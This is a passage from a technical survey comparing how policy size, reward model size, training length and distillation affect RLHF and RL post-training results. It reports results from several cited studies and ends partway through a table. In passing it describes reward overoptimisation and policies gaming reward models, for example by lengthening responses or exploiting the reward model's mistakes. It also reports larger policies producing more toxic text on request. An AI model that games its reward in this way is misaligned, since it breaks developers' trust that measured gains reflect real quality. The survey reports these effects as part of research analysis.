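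The effect of policy size depends on the prompt. When the prompt included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was certain, the 175B policy trained with PPO alone gave true answers 94% of the time, but only 59% of its answers were both true and informative. The 1.3B policy scored 79% on the combined measure. The largest policy followed the instruction to be cautious more closely, which lowers its score when the measure rewards informative answers.

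The same tendency to follow instructions made larger policies produce more harmful text when the prompt asked for it. When told to complete sentences in a biased and offensive way, the 1.3B policy trained with pretraining text scored 0.26 on an automatic toxicity scale, close to its base model's 0.25. The 6B policy scored 0.51 and the 175B policy 0.40, while their base models scored below 0.29.

The alignment tax on reading comprehension grew with policy size. PPO alone lowered the SQuADv2 score of the 1.3B policy by 6.6 points, the 6B policy by 11.2 and the 175B policy by 20.6. Mixing in pretraining text reduced the 175B policy's drop to 4.5 points but made almost no difference to the two smaller policies. On DROP, it recovered little at any size. When the prompt included worked examples, adding pretraining text removed nearly all of the SQuADv2 drop.

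### The alignment tax from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about size and the alignment tax in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies of seven sizes, from 13M to 52B parameters. Crowdworkers talked with language models and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which the reward model then learned to score lower.

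These policies started from context distillation rather than human-written examples. The team gave a 52B base model a prompt designed to make it helpful, honest and harmless, and recorded its next-token probabilities. They then trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without the prompt, and continued training with PPO.

Bai and colleagues averaged scores over seven benchmarks of knowledge, language and common sense. Small policies scored lower after RLHF, a loss the team calls a severe alignment tax. The 13B and 52B policies scored higher than their base models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. The exception was TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, on which even the large policies scored lower. The team also applied RLHF on ordinary conversations to models already fine-tuned on Python code, which lowered the small models' programming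 scores and raised the large ones'. On TruthfulQA, the benefit of RLHF grew with model size, as it did for InstructGPT.

Two features of the study may exaggerate the advantage of size. Almost all the human feedback concerned responses from 52B models, and Bai and colleagues suggest that it may therefore have suited large policies better than small ones, whose writing differed from what the reward model was trained on. They also listed the answer options explicitly in multiple-choice questions, which helped large models and hurt small ones. They warn that this format can make an improvement look more sudden than it is.

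The InstructGPT scores conflict with the idea that larger policies avoid the alignment tax, since PPO alone lowered reading comprehension scores more for the 175B policy than for the 1.3B one. Part of the conflict may come from the tests. A policy that has learned to answer in full, polite sentences can lose F1 points without understanding the passage any less, and Bai and colleagues note that RLHF-trained models are poorly suited to rigid formats. But HellaSwag only requires choosing between given endings, and PPO alone lowered the 175B InstructGPT policy's score there by almost four points, while RLHF raised the 52B Anthropic policy's. A developer can't count on a larger policy to avoid the tax, and should measure it on the abilities that matter for the product.

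### Parallel gains in human preference

RLHF had a simpler effect on crowdworkers' preferences than on benchmark scores. Bai and colleagues found that it raised Elo ratings by about the same amount at every model size they tested, including for policies more than fifty times smaller than the models used to collect the feedback.

They connect this to a regularity in the training runs. For much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and policies of different sizes followed roughly parallel lines when they shared a reward model. In symbols,

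reward = r₀ + s × √KL,

where the starting reward r₀ depends on the policy's size but the slope s does not. A straight line is what one would expect from small changes. If training shifts the policy by a small amount δ, the expected reward rises in proportion to δ and the KL divergence in proportion to δ², so the reward rises with the square root of the divergence.

If the lines are parallel, a developer can measure s in a short run on a small policy, measure r₀ for a large one without training it, and predict the reward model score the large one will reach. That would save most of the compute needed to choose a size. But overoptimisation can make this score diverge from true quality, and the prediction works best early in training. Bai and colleagues also found smaller policies harder to train stably and had to stop some runs early.

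A small policy can gain as much as a large one, but it may need a reward model much larger than itself to do so. In runs that paired each policy with a reward model of its own size, the small policies eventually scored poorly on a separate 52B reward model. Small reward models also had more trouble balancing helpfulness and harmlessness. Giving ten times as much weight to harmlessness during reward model training lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% at 13M parameters, but only 1.5% at 52B.

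### Smaller gains for larger policies

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that larger policies gained less from RLHF. The team, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models, using policies and reward models of 9B, about 32B and about 200B parameters. About 40% of the data was general chat, 30% mathematics and 30% code. They trained each reward model on human preferences for chat and on correct-or-incorrect labels for reasoning problems.

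With a 32B reward model, RLHF raised a 9B policy's average score on three reasoning benchmarks by 4.4 points, but a 200B policy's by only 1.9. The benchmarks were MATH, the science test GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench. Larger policies also gained less with a 200B reward model.

If the critic is the same size as the policy, PPO with a 32B reward model takes 226 billion FLOP per response token for a 9B policy and 3,664 billion for a 200B one. The larger run therefore used 16 times as much compute for less than half the gain, or about 38 times as much per point gained.

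A company that has already pretrained the 200B model may still find the run worthwhile. With 50,000 prompts, four responses to each and 1,000 tokens per response, the run takes 7.3e20 FLOP. That is about 0.015% of the 4.8e24 FLOP needed to pretrain a 200B model at 20 tokens per parameter. Few other uses of that much compute would add two points to a model's reasoning scores.

Longer training helped little after the early gains. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts and tracked the policy as it trained on them. The reward kept rising, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly at first and then barely at all.

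### A larger reward model or more samples

The same study compares two ways to use extra compute with a 9B policy: a 32B reward model instead of a 9B one, and 16 sampled responses per prompt instead of four. The table shows the average over five benchmarks, the three above plus MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Compute figures are relative to the first trained model under each algorithm and assume a 9B critic for PPO.

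| Training of the 9B policy | PPO average | PPO compute (own arithmetic) | GRPO average | GRPO compute (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.7 | – | 50.7 | – |
| 9B reward model, 4 samples | 52.3 | 1× | 52.0 | 1× |
| 32B reward model, 4 samples | 53.5 | 1.3× | 53.6 | 1.4× |
| 9B reward model, 16 samples | 53.0 | 4× | 53.1 | 4× |
| 32B reward model, 16 samples | 53.6 | 5.0× | 53.9 | 5.7× |

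Training with the larger reward model gave a score half a point higher than training with the extra samples, under both algorithms. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the larger reward model also needs much less compute. Even if the developer initialises the critic from the 32B reward model, PPO compute rises 2.3-fold, compared with fourfold for the extra samples. With the larger reward model, going from four samples to 16 added 0.1 points under PPO and 0.3 under GRPO.

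Training the larger reward model also takes more compute. In a PPO run with 50,000 prompts and 1,000-token responses, choosing the 32B reward model over the extra samples saves 9.9e19 FLOP. That is roughly the extra compute needed to train a 32B reward model instead of a 9B one on 360,000 pairs of responses. Pretraining a 32B model takes far more, 1.2e23 FLOP, so the advice suits developers who already have one or can download it.

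The result was the opposite for general chat. On AlignBench, a Chinese alignment benchmark from which the team removed the reasoning questions, policies trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better than those trained with the larger one, and scores fell significantly with 16 samples. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model fitted noise in the human preferences. Their reasoning data had correctness labels, which give a larger model something consistent to learn.

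*Nemotron-Cascade* trained a 7B policy with reward models of different sizes, and the 72B reward model gave the best Arena Hard score after a correction for style. The 7B reward model had raised scores mainly by making responses longer. The 72B model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while programming scores differed by less than 1%. This experiment is the part of the study closest to alignment, but its results may not hold elsewhere.

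Better reward data was another alternative to a larger policy. In a separate test on 11,000 mathematics questions, Hou and colleagues varied the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. For the same total amount of data, more questions with fewer solutions each gave better best-of-N results. They also tried process reward models, which score every step of a solution instead of only the whole. These were better on mathematics, the only subject for which the team had labelled the steps, but had no consistent advantage on science or programming.

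### Why larger policies might gain less

The gains may shrink partly because a stronger policy has fewer mistakes left to correct, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The 9B policy started at an average of 32.3 on the three reasoning benchmarks, so its gain of 4.4 points removed 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy gained 1.9 points, which would be the same share only if it had started at about 71. Even with a perfect score on MATH, it would then have needed to average 56 on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, where the 9B policy averaged 24. If it had started at 50, it would have removed 3.8% of its errors.

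The larger policy may also have moved less from its starting point. Hou and colleagues used the same training strategy for every size but did not hold the KL divergence fixed. Gao and colleagues had found that a 6B policy moved less than a 1.2B one in the same number of steps. If the same happened here, the 200B policy may have been further from its peak when training stopped, and a higher learning rate or a longer run might have recovered some of the difference.

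Hou and colleagues suspect that larger policies gain less because the reward models are inaccurate. A 32B reward model is more than three times the size of a 9B policy but less than a sixth the size of a 200B one, and it may not detect improvements in answers that are already good. Their results partly contradict this explanation, because the gains also fell with a 200B reward model, which matched the largest policy in size. For the 9B policy, best-of-N sampling with the same reward models improved reasoning scores much more than PPO did, so the reward models could identify better answers that PPO did not train the policy to produce. InstructGPT is another counterexample, because its 175B policy gained more on TruthfulQA than the smaller policies did, with a reward model one twenty-ninth its size.

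Size is a poor measure of a reward model's strength. Dou and colleagues used PPO to train a Llama-3.1 policy with their 7B POLAR reward model, which raised the policy's average over 20 benchmarks by 9.0%. That average was 6.7% higher than when they trained the same policy with a 72B WorldPM reward model. A verifiable reward would separate the two explanations better, since its accuracy doesn't depend on the size of any model.

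The choice of prompts is another possible explanation, though none of these experiments isolates it. PPO and GRPO learn from differences between good and bad responses. If a policy solves a problem half the time, four samples will be all right or all wrong 12.5% of the time. If it solves the problem 90% of the time, this rises to 66%, and comparing the samples in those cases gives no information about correctness. Hou and colleagues rescaled the four scores for each prompt to the same spread, which would magnify any small, possibly mistaken differences in the reward model's scores for equally correct answers. A larger policy trained on the same problems would produce four correct answers more often. Using harder problems would remedy this without requiring a larger model.

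Experiments with models of up to 3B parameters support the idea that a reward model has to suit the policy it trains. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, different starting policies improved most in true reward with different reward models. One reward model spread its scores most widely for every policy, so training with it raised those scores the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. A study that trains different policies with the same reward model may therefore partly measure how well each policy suits that reward model.

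More recent work has not settled whether large policies gain less. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of up to 8B parameters on creative writing, but compared them by peak rating and by the average rating of the five best snapshots, which don't measure how much each policy improved. The gains measured so far seem to depend on the task. With larger policies, they fell on reasoning problems, stayed level in crowdworkers' preferences and rose on TruthfulQA.

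### A larger policy or fresh responses

Developers who use DPO or a similar method don't generate new responses from the policy during training. A larger policy might make up for the resulting loss in performance, since it may generalise better from the same data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested this idea, among several others, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

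One study compared offline and online training using the same loss function, which was similar to DPO's. Offline training used a fixed dataset of response pairs. Online training generated new pairs from the current policy, and a preference model trained on the same dataset chose the better response in each. An 11B gold evaluator supplied the original labels and judged the final policies, most of which had 770M parameters. The online policies generally won more comparisons than the offline policies at the same KL divergence, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

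The gap between online and offline training persisted when Tang and colleagues used larger policies. Their other experiments suggest why size alone might not close it. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. The offline policy improved little, except on general chat, although it had seen the same responses as the online policy. Training on pairs written by a strong, fully trained policy didn't close the gap either. The responses seem to need to come from the current policy, so that the comparisons concern mistakes it still makes.

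The offline policies also became better at telling good responses from bad ones without becoming better at writing good ones. When Tang and colleagues used the policies to classify the original response pairs, the offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy. The online policies stayed near or below 50% but still wrote better responses. A larger policy that classifies response pairs more accurately may therefore not write much better responses.

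Offline training takes 8N FLOP per response token, where N is the policy's parameter count. Online training takes 12N if the preference model is the same size as the policy, because the policy also has to generate each response and the preference model has to process it. Doubling the size of an offline policy raises its training compute to 16N, which is more than online training needs at the original size, excluding the compute to train the preference model. It also doubles the compute for every response the policy generates after training. Tang and colleagues compared the methods at equal KL divergence rather than equal compute, so their results don't show whether a larger offline policy could beat a smaller online one. For a developer who already has a preference model, however, generating fresh responses adds less compute than doubling the policy's size, so it is the option to try first.

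## A larger model or longer training at the same compute

A developer with a fixed compute budget for reinforcement learning can train a larger policy or train a smaller one for longer. GRPO with a verifiable reward takes about 10 FLOP per parameter for each response token, so 7e18 FLOP is enough to train a 7B policy on 100,000 responses of 1,000 tokens, or a 70B policy on 10,000. If each update uses 1,000 responses, the 7B policy gets 100 updates and the 70B policy gets 10. The larger policy is better only if its higher starting quality, together with anything extra it learns from each response, makes up for the tenfold cut in training.

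Nearly all the controlled experiments on this choice use mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. Using this reward avoids the reward model errors that complicated the earlier comparisons of policy size. However, the results cover only training for correct answers, not for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness.

### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

The widest comparison of sizes comes from Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained 63 models with GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. A response earned a reward of 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The test loss L is the share of 500 held-out problems that the policy fails to solve, and the results fit

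log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

C is the training compute, E(N) sets the overall level of the loss for a policy with N parameters, and k(N) sets how quickly the loss falls. As the policy grows, k(N) rises towards K_max, and it reaches half of K_max when N equals N₀.

The team fitted K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4B on base models up to 32B, then used these values to predict the 72B model's learning efficiency, k. The prediction was close to the measured value. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−k). For the 7B policy, k is 0.152 / (1 + 17.4/7) = 0.044, so the loss falls by 10%. After training, this policy solved 33.8% of the problems, a loss of 0.662. If the trend continued, ten times as much compute would lower the loss to 0.599, and the policy would solve 40%.

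The table repeats this calculation for five sizes. The last column shows the factor by which each policy's training compute would have to increase for it to match the trained policy of the next size up.

| Base model | Problems solved after training | k(N) (own arithmetic) | Fall in loss from 10× compute (own arithmetic) | Extra problems solved, in points (own arithmetic) | Compute needed to match the next size (own arithmetic) |
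|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 18.2% | 0.022 | 5% | 4 | over 10,000× |
| 7B | 33.8% | 0.044 | 10% | 6 | 70× |
| 14B | 45.0% | 0.068 | 14% | 8 | 14× |
| 32B | 54.0% | 0.098 | 20% | 9 | 5× |
| 72B | 60.7% | 0.122 | 25% | 10 | – |

Training the next size up on the same number of tokens takes only 2 to 2.3 times as much compute. For a developer who can download every size, solving more problems therefore took less compute with a larger policy than with longer training, though the larger policy's advantage was much smaller at 32B than at 7B. The multiples are rough, especially for small policies. A second fit, which predicts the rest of each run from its early part, gives about 50× instead of 70× for the 7B policy.

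The compute used for serving can reverse the choice between 32B and 72B. Suppose the run uses 50,000 problems with eight responses of 1,000 tokens each (the number and length of the responses are invented). Training the 72B policy then takes 2.9e20 FLOP, while training the 32B policy for five times as long takes 6.4e20. The 72B policy uses more compute per response, which cancels that saving after about 4.4 million responses to users. A company that had to pretrain the 72B model would never recover the extra pretraining compute through savings in fine-tuning.

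At equal compute, larger policies had lower loss at sizes up to 32B. But early in training, the 32B policy had a lower loss than the 72B one because the same compute trained it on 2.25 times as many response tokens. According to the law, training on fewer tokens raises the 72B policy's loss by a factor of 2.25^0.122, or about 10%. The 72B policy can reach a lower loss than the 32B one only once its advantage at equal amounts of data is larger than that. For a 14B policy compared with a 7B one, the corresponding increase is about 5%.

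Some of the rise in k(N) comes from how the team measured loss. Solving five more problems per hundred lowers the loss by 5% for the trained 0.5B policy but by 13% for the 72B policy, which has fewer unsolved problems left. The column of extra problems solved avoids this effect. The gains there still grow with model size, but they are almost the same at 32B and 72B.

The difficulty of the problems also favored the larger policies. The 0.5B policy solved only 7% of problems even after training, so at least 56% of its groups of eight responses would contain no correct answer for GRPO to learn from. For the 7B policy, the minimum would be 4%. Easier problems might have given small policies more to learn from.

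Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of 1B, 3B, 8B and 70B. The same formula fitted well, but with different coefficients. K_max was between 0.074 and 0.091 for Llama, compared with 0.128 to 0.148 for the instruction-tuned Qwen models. The 70B Llama policy solved about 50% of the held-out problems and the 72B Qwen policy about 59%. A developer can expect the curve to have the same shape for another family of models, but has to measure its slope again.

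Longer training doesn't necessarily require more problems. With the total amount of training held fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did not significantly affect the final loss, but repeating it 100 times caused overfitting.

The gains barely extended beyond mathematics. Training improved scores on other mathematics benchmarks, from school problems to competition questions, but code generation and science scores hardly changed at any model size. The larger policies got worse at logic puzzles, most clearly at 14B.

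### Ceilings on longer training

A power law allows the loss to keep falling for as long as training continues. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that it levels off instead. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods, mostly on an 8B model solving mathematics problems, and combined the best choices into a method called ScaleRL. They describe the pass rate R after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

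R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling, the pass rate the policy would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the policy has made half of its total gain. B sets how steeply the pass rate rises around C_mid. With B = 1.92, the value for the standard 8B run, the policy has made 79% of its total gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

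The largest run trained the 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve of this form, fitted to data from the first 50,000 hours, predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate did level off near there. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the policy would eventually solve every problem. A small policy may reach its ceiling before it matches a larger one, so the compute multiples in the previous table are best read as minimums. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues themselves offer an alternative formula in which each model size has a loss that no amount of training can remove.

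Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only some of these groups for each token. Scout has 16 experts and uses 17 billion parameters per token.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 8B, responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
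| 8B, batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Scout overtook the 8B model's best performance with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute. The difference between the two models' performance ceilings is well outside the error margin of 0.02 that the team estimated from three repeated runs. Scout also exceeded the length limit less often, with more than 98% of its responses finishing within the limit throughout the run. Runs with 10% to 15% of responses cut short usually became unstable.

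This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining. Scout takes about twice as much compute per token to serve, and it needs memory for all its experts, including those that a given token doesn't use.

Longer responses and larger batches each raised the 8B model's ceiling by 0.035, about a third of the difference between the standard run and Scout. Both changes slowed early training, with C_mid more than four times as high, so they would look worse to a developer with a small budget.

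A numerical correction had an even larger effect. The software that generates responses and the software that updates the policy can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using higher precision in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the method. That gain is nearly as large as the gain from moving from 8B to Scout, and it required almost no extra compute. In the finished method, removing the correction made little difference to the 8B model because other changes had already made training more stable. A policy that has stopped improving may therefore have a fault in its training setup rather than too few parameters. More training won't fix such a fault, as Khatri and colleagues point out in their conference slides on methods with low ceilings.

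### More responses or more updates

A developer who keeps the smaller policy still has to decide how to use the compute this frees. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide the total number of responses, which they use as the measure of compute, into three factors:

C = problems per batch × responses per problem × updates.

Experiments on three models with between 4B and 8B parameters took about 120,000 GPU-hours. With few responses per problem, the policy improved quickly and then stopped. With more, it improved more slowly but for longer, so the best number of responses per problem rose with the compute budget, up to a limit. In the experiments with 32 problems per batch, which used up to 2,048 responses per problem, that limit was 512 on easy problems and lower on hard ones.

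On easy problems, extra responses made the policy more reliable at finding answers it could already reach. On hard problems, they made the sample more likely to contain a rare correct answer. If a policy solves a problem once in 200 attempts, for example, a sample of eight responses has a 4% chance of containing a correct answer, and a sample of 512 has a 92% chance (own arithmetic).

Training a small policy "for longer" can mean more updates or larger samples, which are not interchangeable. Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect from varying the number of responses per problem, but they tried only 8 to 32 and reduced the number of problems to keep the batch size constant. A comparison between a large policy and a small one is fair only if the developer has divided compute sensibly between updates and samples for both. Tan and colleagues tested this division only at 7B, where the best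 number of responses rose with the compute budget.

### Dividing the budget between search, learning and reward

Learned rewards require additional compute. Wilhelm and Kao divide total compute into search (generating responses), learning (updating the policy) and reward (running any model that scores the responses). Their main variable is the update share, the fraction of compute used for learning.

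They trained Qwen2.5 policies of 1.5B, 3B and 7B on mathematics with GRPO and LoRA, sampling two responses per problem. The compute budgets were tiny, labelled 1.1e16 to 2.4e16 FLOP. They kept compute roughly equal across policy sizes by giving larger policies proportionally fewer updates. At the smallest budget, a 1.5B policy got 46 to 65 updates, depending on the number of LoRA parameters, and a 7B policy got 10 to 14.

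The 3B policy was also trained with five kinds of reward. Three used only rules: one checked the final answer, one added points for format, and one gave partial credit for close answers. The fourth used a low-compute approximation of a process reward model, and the fifth used an actual 7B process reward model. The runs with the highest reward had an update share of about 0.72 with the rule-based rewards and 0.44 to 0.45 with the process rewards.

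Most of this difference follows from the way the compute is counted. Generation takes 2N FLOP per token, and the team counts a LoRA update as at least 85% of the usual 6N, or 5.1N. If each response token is generated once and used in one update, the update share is 5.1 / (2 + 5.1) = 0.72 for a policy of any size. A 3B policy uses 6 billion FLOP per token for generation and 15.3 billion for the update. A 7B process reward model adds 14 billion, which lowers the update share to 0.43. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the lower share doesn't mean that process rewards require less learning. The figures show how much of a small policy's budget a reward model can take up, but they are little help in deciding how many updates to run.

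The best setting also depended on the measure used. The team compared three settings for each kind of reward, labelled a40, a100 and a180. Accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks was usually highest at a180, which put the most compute into updates. Reasoning quality, as rated by a judge, was highest at a100 in all three cases where the team used the judge. The best accuracy was 71.4% with the actual process reward model and 70.8% with a simple check of the final answer. Sampling error alone is about two points on 500 questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the process reward model, which takes more resources, produced a better policy.

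Wilhelm and Kao propose finding the right division with a grid of short pilot runs, a procedure they call RACE. For one policy size, reward and budget at a time, the developer fits

reward = a × (log ρ)² + b × log ρ + c,

where ρ is the update share, and then runs longer tests near the peak of the curve. If the peak is at the edge of the grid, the next tests go beyond that edge. If the fit is unstable, the developer stays close to the best pilot run.

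The procedure correctly sorted held-out runs into high and low update shares, but the new runs it led to did not improve on the best reward already in the grid. In the experiments on policy size, the average reward for each budget predicted reward with lower error than any curve the team tested. The grid therefore contains no reliable evidence that the update share affected reward. The team used one model family and few repeated runs, and presents the procedure only as a way to decide which longer runs are worth trying. More usefully, the team recommends reporting search, learning and reward compute separately, because two runs with the same total can involve very different amounts of training.

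### When the budget includes pretraining

All of these comparisons treat the starting model as free. Shen and colleagues included pretraining in the budget by using small chess models, which are cheap enough to train many times. They ran reinforcement learning on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, and fitted

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where C is the reinforcement learning compute, C_ref is a fixed reference amount and T is the number of pretraining tokens. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the gain from each further tenfold increase.

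Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. The rate of improvement, g, depended more on the amount of pretraining text than on the number of parameters. A small model with long pretraining can therefore learn quickly in reinforcement learning. In a check on mathematics with a single 1B language model, checkpoints with more pretraining also reached higher scores and improved faster.

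The team then used the formula to search for the best way to divide budgets of 1e17 to 1e21 FLOP. The best model size and the share for reinforcement learning both grew with the budget. The share rose from about 20% when a 50M model was best to 28% when a 680M model was best. A developer with a growing budget should therefore increase model size, pretraining and reinforcement learning together. These percentages may not apply to language models. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

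Extra reinforcement learning kept raising the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, but it did little to raise the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, except for the smallest chess model. More pretraining was often the better way to raise the second share. The first-attempt share matters more if users see one answer, but if the system samples many answers and selects the best, a better base model may be worth more than a longer reinforcement learning run.

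### Distilling a larger model into a smaller one

A third option is to train a large model and use it as a teacher for a small one. In on-policy distillation, the small model, or student, writes a response, and the teacher calculates its own probabilities for each next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Checking the final answer provides one reward for the whole response, whereas the teacher provides a target at every token, even when the final answer is wrong.

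The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this with reinforcement learning. Both runs started from the same 8B checkpoint, which had already been trained on responses written by larger models.

| Qwen3 8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
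| After on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU-hours. It also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 90.0% to 93.3% for 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% for 2025, while reinforcement learning left both shares unchanged. Each year's competition has only 30 problems, so each increase is one problem.

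Each training step takes at least as much compute, so the saving comes from needing fewer steps. A 4B student with an 8B teacher uses 48 billion FLOP per response token, compared with 40 billion for GRPO with a reference model of the student's size (own arithmetic). *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), which used models of these sizes, describes the extra compute as marginal. Its method combines distillation with reinforcement learning, and the steps soon took less time than ordinary GRPO steps because the student learned to write shorter responses, like its teacher's.

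Estimates of the saving vary widely. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines, claimed that distillation used compute 50 to 100 times more efficiently, based on 7 to 10 times fewer updates. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), which was written to test that claim, notes that the post does not give separate GPU-hours for the two methods. The tenfold saving in the Qwen3 report was measured directly in GPU-hours, but for only one model and one pair of training setups. A better reinforcement learning method might have narrowed the gap.

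The 1,800 GPU-hours also exclude the compute used to train the teacher. This doesn't matter for a developer who already has a suitable larger model. For one who doesn't, each student saves about 16,000 GPU-hours, so if the teacher took 100,000 GPU-hours to train (an invented figure), it would take seven students for the savings to exceed that. Seven is realistic, because large developers often release models in several sizes. The Qwen team used the same approach to build small models that handle both images and text, and says in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) that it greatly reduced the compute required.

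In distillation, a developer uses the larger model during training to teach a small model, which then answers users, so serving takes little compute. Using a large reward model with a small policy saves compute in a similar way, but a teacher has to be good at writing responses, not only at judging them.

### From correct answers to human preferences

None of these experiments compares policy sizes at equal compute with a reward learned from human preferences. A larger policy still takes more compute per token in that setting, but a large reward model makes the relative difference in training compute smaller. With a 70B reward model and GRPO, a 7B policy takes 210 billion FLOP per response token and a 14B policy takes 280 billion. At the same compute budget, the 14B policy can therefore train on three-quarters as many responses as the 7B policy, compared with half as many under a verifiable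 reward. The reward model does not reduce the difference in compute needed to serve the two policies.

Longer training is riskier with a learned reward. Training for too long in mathematics mostly wastes compute, because the pass rate levels off, but with a reward model it can also make the policy worse through overoptimisation. The length of a useful run depends on how long the reward model stays reliable, and spare compute may be better used on a larger reward model or fresh comparisons. Repeating the same prompts 25 times may also be less safe, since each pass gives the policy another chance to exploit the reward model's mistakes on them.

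The finding that larger policies have steeper learning curves is the one least likely to carry over. With learned rewards, Bai and colleagues found about equal gains at every policy size, and Hou and colleagues found smaller gains for larger policies.

Training on mathematics left programming and science scores unchanged, so there is little reason to expect it to make a policy more honest or better at refusing harmful requests. Each of these behaviours probably needs its own training signal, and the best policy size may differ between them.

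Distillation is easier to extend to alignment, because a teacher can give next-token probabilities for any response, whether or not a program could check it. But the student will also learn the teacher's faults, including any the teacher learned by exploiting its own reward model. Size still matters after distillation. On IFEval, the Qwen3-VL instruction models scored 68.2 at 2B, 82.3 at 4B and 83.7 at 8B. On the second version of Arena-Hard, they scored 6.4, 30.4 and 46.3. The 4B student was almost as good as the 8B student at following checkable instructions, but well behind it on the open-ended requests for which developers most often rely on human preferences.

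## Small models in supporting roles

Distillation uses a large model to train a small one, but developers also use small models to help align large ones. The 6B reward model used to train the 175B InstructGPT policy is an early example. A small model can also correct a large model's answers, label its preference data, choose its training examples or supply its training targets. A pass through a small model takes less compute than a pass through a large one, but the overall saving depends on how often the small model runs and whether the large model ends up as good as it would have been without the shortcut.

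### A small module beside a frozen model

The Residual Aligner, which *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) introduces, is a small language model that runs beside a larger one whose parameters stay fixed. At each step the large model proposes several candidates for the next token. The small model reads the same prompt and the text so far, gives each candidate a probability, and the system draws one candidate in proportion to these probabilities. The result approximates

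P(aligned) ∝ P(large) × P(small).

In an invented example, the large model gives a 60% probability to a word that begins a harmful answer and 40% to one that begins a refusal, while the small model gives them 10% and 30%. Multiplying the two models' probabilities gives 0.06 for the harmful answer and 0.12 for the refusal, so after rescaling the refusal has a 67% chance. The small model can reverse the large model's ranking, but it can't add a word that wasn't among the large model's candidates.

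Training raises the small model's probability for good responses and slightly lowers it for the large model's own responses. With supervised data, the developer first has to generate a response from the large model for every prompt. Preference data already includes rejected responses, which can be used in place of the large model's, so training doesn't need the large model.

The paper claims that training a 1B module for an 8B model is 4 times as efficient as SFT on the 8B model and 13.33 times as efficient as DPO. It counts a forward pass of the 8B model over one response as one unit of compute and a backward pass as two, so SFT takes three units per example. The module processes two responses but is an eighth of the size, so it takes 0.75 units, which gives the factor of 4. DPO takes eight units per pair: four for the forward passes of the policy and the reference model, and four for the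 policy's backward passes. That makes the module about 10.7 times as efficient as DPO, whereas a factor of 13.33 would require DPO to take ten units.

The SFT figure also leaves out generating the large model's responses, which takes another unit per example. Including it raises the module's total to 1.75 units and cuts the saving from 4 times to 1.7. The saving in time may be smaller still, because generation is slow relative to the number of operations it needs. The paper lists the Llama module at 1B parameters in the results but 3B in the description of the setup. With a 3B module, the saving over DPO would be 3.6 times.

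These factors matter only if the module matches the results of full training. The table gives length-corrected win rates against the preferred responses in the Anthropic-HH dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

| Large model and test | SFT | SFT + module | DPO | DPO + module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, helpfulness | 58.6 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
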